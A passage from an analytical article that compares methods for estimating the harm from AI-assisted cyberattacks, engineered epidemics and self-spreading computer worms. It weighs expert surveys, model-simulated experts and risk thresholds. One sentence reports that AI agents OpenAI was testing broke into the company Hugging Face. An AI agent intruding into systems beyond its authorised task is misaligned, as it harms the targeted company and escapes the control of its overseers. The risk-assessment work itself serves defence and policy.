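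The close match between the experts' probabilities and the language model's is weak evidence that either set is accurate. Both started from the same baseline figures and benchmark tasks, and estimates that move only slightly from a shared baseline will be close to each other. The language model probably also learned from much of the same published material on cybercrime that the experts had read, so a mistake in that material could affect both. Agreement among the five simulated experts is even weaker evidence, because they are one model given five descriptions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that even the human experts might all be far from the true value.

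The language model's narrower ranges also lowered its estimates of expected harm. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, expected harm fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of late 2025. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the fall came from the narrower ranges, which left out rare, very costly attacks that raise the average. In an invented example, nine in ten ransomware attacks cost $1 million and one in ten costs $50 million, so the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI changes nothing, but gives a range of $0.5 million to $2 million, cuts the expected damage by about 80 per cent.

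### Bioterrorism and computer worms

GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, has published two estimates that rely more on history. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Attacks with biological weapons have been very rare, so Righetti supplemented past cases with reference classes (comparable events in other fields), interviews and a forecasting survey. His model has six inputs: how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

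Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to succeed in the laboratory and also helped attackers plan. He estimated that this would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (90 per cent range for the higher figure: 1,200 to 305,000). Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed his analysis and gave their own estimates, with medians of 2,000 deaths without the AI and 8,000 with it. His reasoning may have influenced their estimates.

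His central figures are medians, but expected harm is an average, which is much higher when the range is this lopsided. If the uncertainty roughly follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average is about four times the median. A government that budgeted for the median would prepare for about a quarter of the expected loss.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. The main bottleneck they identify is the ability to write what they call an elite exploit, which takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim. They asked people to compare a world with no further progress in AI with one where anyone can download an AI system that has no safeguards and enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write such an exploit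 within three months.

In the main round of the survey, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded, but only six of the experts completed every part. If those six had been chosen at random, the range from their lowest answer to their highest would be a 97 per cent confidence interval for the profession's median view. They were a convenience sample, so even that range may be too narrow.

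Halstead and Righetti estimated expected damage in two ways. They asked respondents for the probability of a worm that causes at least $10 billion in damage, then combined it with their own assumption about its size. They also asked respondents to spread their probability over bands of total damage.

| Expected damage in 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI progress, from the chance of a $10 billion worm | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
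| No further AI progress, from the damage bands | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| AI writes elite exploits, from the damage bands | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Changing the question raised the baseline sixfold for the experts and tenfold for the superforecasters, more than the supposed advance in AI did. The two questions differ slightly in scope, because the first leaves out smaller worms and repeat attacks. But Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to account for most of the damage, and they consider the higher baselines implausible. Since 2009, two data-destroying worms have cost at least $1 billion each: WannaCry, at about $1 billion, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion. Their combined cost averages around $1 billion a year.

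However, history is a weak check here. Two attacks in 16 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one every 66 years to almost one every two years. Halstead and Righetti also estimate that slightly different versions of the same worms could have caused about $100 billion in damage, and one such attack every 20 years would raise average annual damage by $5 billion.

Some of the excess may come from a single range of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 per cent chance to total damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected annual damage. Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound for one worm is only $150 billion. People find it hard to distinguish a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but here that difference changes the estimate by billions of dollars a year.

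The report's main result, a two- to fivefold rise in expected damage, is probably more reliable than the dollar figures, because an error that inflates both scenarios by the same factor changes the difference between them but not the ratio. If baseline damage is $1 billion a year, the ratio implies $1 billion to $4 billion of extra damage a year, whereas the respondents' own figures imply $23 billion for the median superforecaster and $52 billion for the median expert.

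Similar estimates of total harm can also hide disagreement. The researchers, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed on the size of the risk to within a factor of ten, but disagreed about which attackers would cause the damage. This disagreement matters when choosing a response because respondents expected safeguards on AI systems to hinder low-skilled hackers much more than states.

The survey's forecasts of AI progress already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite exploit level in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives two dates for each group). Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative because Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at writing exploits, although they don't claim it reached the elite level. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters greatly overestimated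 how many beginners with AI would finish. Because the errors go in both directions, no simple correction factor can fix expert estimates.

### Networks, costs and bands

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose building risk thresholds with Bayesian networks, which SaferAI's models also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones that lead to it. The researchers illustrate the method with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

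The main attraction of a network is that new evidence about one event updates all the events linked to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts see a 30 per cent chance that AI-written messages double the rate at which staff click on a malicious link. A company then runs a mock phishing exercise and gets a result that is four times as likely if the doubling is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, so the probability becomes 63 per cent, and the network recalculates the expected number of stolen passwords and the resulting losses. These estimates still depend on the analysts' original 30 per cent and on somebody's decision about which events to link.

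Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help attackers instead of estimating annual losses. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They described seven typical kinds of attack and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, money or skill. They then built 50 challenges to test whether AI could reduce those requirements. DeepMind concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough abilities, but today's models are much stronger.

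In an invented example, an attack costs $100,000, including $70,000 to find a flaw and $5,000 to write fraudulent emails. If AI halves the cost of the emails, the attacker saves 2.5 per cent of the total, but halving the cost of finding the flaw saves 35 per cent. Costs are easier to check than worldwide losses because testers can time professionals working with and without AI. But a finance director would need to know how many more attacks will follow, which a cost saving doesn't show.

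In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have assessors place each route to harm in a broad band of probability and a broad band of severity. Bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but they lose information. If each band spans a factor of ten, a scenario with a probability of 0.1 to 1 per cent and damage of $1 billion to $10 billion has an expected loss of $1 million to $100 million. Two scenarios in the same two bands could therefore differ in expected loss by a factor of 100. Many scenarios in a low band can also add up to a high risk, even though each is rated low.

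### Attackers who change targets

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticised this kind of multiplication in 2008, when American officials were using a similar formula to allocate counterterrorism funding. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, he argued that attackers choose targets in response to defences, so the probability of an attack is not a fixed property of the target.

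In an invented example, criminals make 900 attempts a year on email assistant X and 100 on its rival Y. On each, 10 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10,000, so the total loss is $1 million. X's maker then adds a filter that cuts the success rate on X to 1 per cent. If attackers keep making the same number of attempts on each product, the loss falls to $190,000. If they all switch to Y, 100 attempts still succeed and the loss stays at $1 million. The real result would probably be somewhere in between, because learning to attack a different product takes effort.

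Murray and colleagues do not model how defenders respond to AI because they assume attackers will adopt it sooner, though they say their models could include such responses. When Halstead and Righetti estimate damage from the chance of a $10 billion worm, they count only the first such worm, because it could inspire imitators or lead companies to improve their security. This makes the estimate easier to defend but leaves out those later effects. Cox proposes modelling the attacker as someone who sees the defences and then picks the best remaining option, but this requires estimates of what attackers want and know, which are no easier to obtain.

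### Steps that succeed together

Most intrusions take several steps, and a risk model has to combine their probabilities. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and half of companies are weakly defended and half are well defended (all figures are invented). Each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time at weakly defended companies and 10 per cent of the time at well-defended ones. The average success rate for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying ten of these averages gives a 0.1 per cent chance of completing the attack. The true chance is 17 per cent, nearly all of it from the weakly defended companies.

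SaferAI's experts therefore estimated each step's chance of success assuming the previous step had worked. In the example, this raises the chance of each later step from 50 to 82 per cent, because an attacker who has just succeeded is probably inside a weakly defended company. The product becomes 8.4 per cent, which is much closer to the true figure than 0.1 per cent but still only half of it. It would be exactly right if the experts took the question to mean that all the earlier steps had worked, but it is hard to make such estimates intuitively for ten steps at several levels of AI ability.

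Dependence between the other inputs can matter just as much. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will attempt it and existing ones will attempt it more often. A model that draws the number of attackers and the damage independently will underestimate how often both are high in the same year.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

Leaving a scenario out of a risk model has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks with a substantial history when they chose their nine scenarios. That makes the baselines easier to estimate, but it leaves out attacks that only AI makes possible. They accept that their method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack and that nine narrow scenarios can't show how total cyber risk will change.

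All nine scenarios begin with human attackers, from hobbyists to powerful states. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face, as OpenAI later reported. An estimate that multiplies the number of criminals by their yearly attempts would not have included that attack.

Even where people are in charge, the assumption that human limits constrain attacks is becoming less reliable. Jackson and colleagues cite an Anthropic investigation, published in November 2025, which found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. In the SaferAI study, the language model's explanation for its estimates of attempts per attacker included constraints such as a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest. A lack of infrastructure may matter less to attackers whose agents can set it up.

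Analysts can add a scenario once it has happened, and they can make a rough allowance for kinds of incident that haven't been recorded yet. In an invented example, four of the last 50 recorded incidents were each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then gives about an 8 per cent chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The method assumes that the future resembles the past, and it doesn't measure how much damage the new kind would do.

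Other simplifications push the totals up. SaferAI's models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, although safeguards will stop some attackers. Because there are errors in both directions, nobody can say whether the totals are too high or too low.

### Numbers that look too precise

Halstead and Righetti accept that a single figure can suggest more confidence than the evidence supports, and that people may give it too much weight. They reply that the usual alternative is an expert's unstated intuition, which is just as prone to bias and harder to challenge. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may be thinking of losses that differ by a factor of 100. If they fill in the same model, they can find the input they disagree about. Righetti's bioterrorism model is online so that readers can enter their own assumptions.

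Experts can disagree even when they use explicit models. Righetti notes that experts with similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents. But such disagreements at least show where better evidence would help.

Modellers also argue that numbers can be proved wrong, which is true of many inputs but hardly true of the totals for rare events. If the annual probability of an epidemic attack is 0.15 per cent, there is a 98.5 per cent chance of ten years without one. If it is 1 per cent, the chance is still 90 per cent, so a decade without an attack would barely help to show which estimate is better. A trial can test an input much sooner, such as the claim that AI enables another 10 per cent of science graduates to do the laboratory work.

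### Decisions that rough estimates can support

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help people set priorities. A ranking of defences can still be right despite large errors if the errors affect every option equally. For example, if the estimated damage per attack is ten times too high throughout, the same defence is still the most valuable. The ranking is less reliable when attackers can avoid one defence by changing targets, as they could with the filter on assistant X. Offline backups are safer in this respect because they limit ransomware damage however the attacker got in.

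A risk model can also help testers choose the next test, but measuring a single input may not reduce the uncertainty much. SaferAI found that the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed about equally to the uncertainty. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, as in the example at the start, learning one of them exactly would reduce the overall error only from a factor of nine to about 6.7. The worm study gives testers a clearer target because it identifies one ability that much of the risk depends on. A developer can test whether its AI model helps moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits, and get a useful answer without knowing the damage in dollars.

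Comparing an estimate with a risk threshold requires more precision. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his AI scenario at about $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death, which would fall short. Both estimates have ranges that extend far above and below the threshold. A rule based on the median could lead to opposite conclusions from two estimates that differ by only a factor of two, so a developer would have to decide beforehand what chance of exceeding the threshold is acceptable.

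Most AI developers define their thresholds by what a model can do rather than by the losses it could cause. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the thresholds in force around the start of 2026 and found that they were typically not based on specific threat models. Amazon's, for example, refers to material uplift for a moderately skilled attacker but does not quantify it. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not set a threshold for it.

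The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, signatories must describe scenarios, use methods that are at least state of the art to model how those scenarios could lead to harm, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimates can be quantitative or qualitative, so a developer may report a risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. Signatories must also decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, ordinarily with measurable tiers of model capability. They may also base the tiers on risk estimates, but the Code doesn't require a limit in dollars or deaths.

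Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this directly would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and add backups. Two independent systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

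The failure rates of safeguards on AI systems can't simply be multiplied, as those of independent aircraft parts can. Two filters that each miss one malicious message in 32,000 would together miss about one in a billion only if their mistakes were unrelated, and an attacker will look for a message that gets past both. People estimating the risk of misuse also lack the failure records that engineers have for aircraft parts. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the annual probability of an attack that causes an epidemic, assuming no further help from AI, runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a factor of 70.
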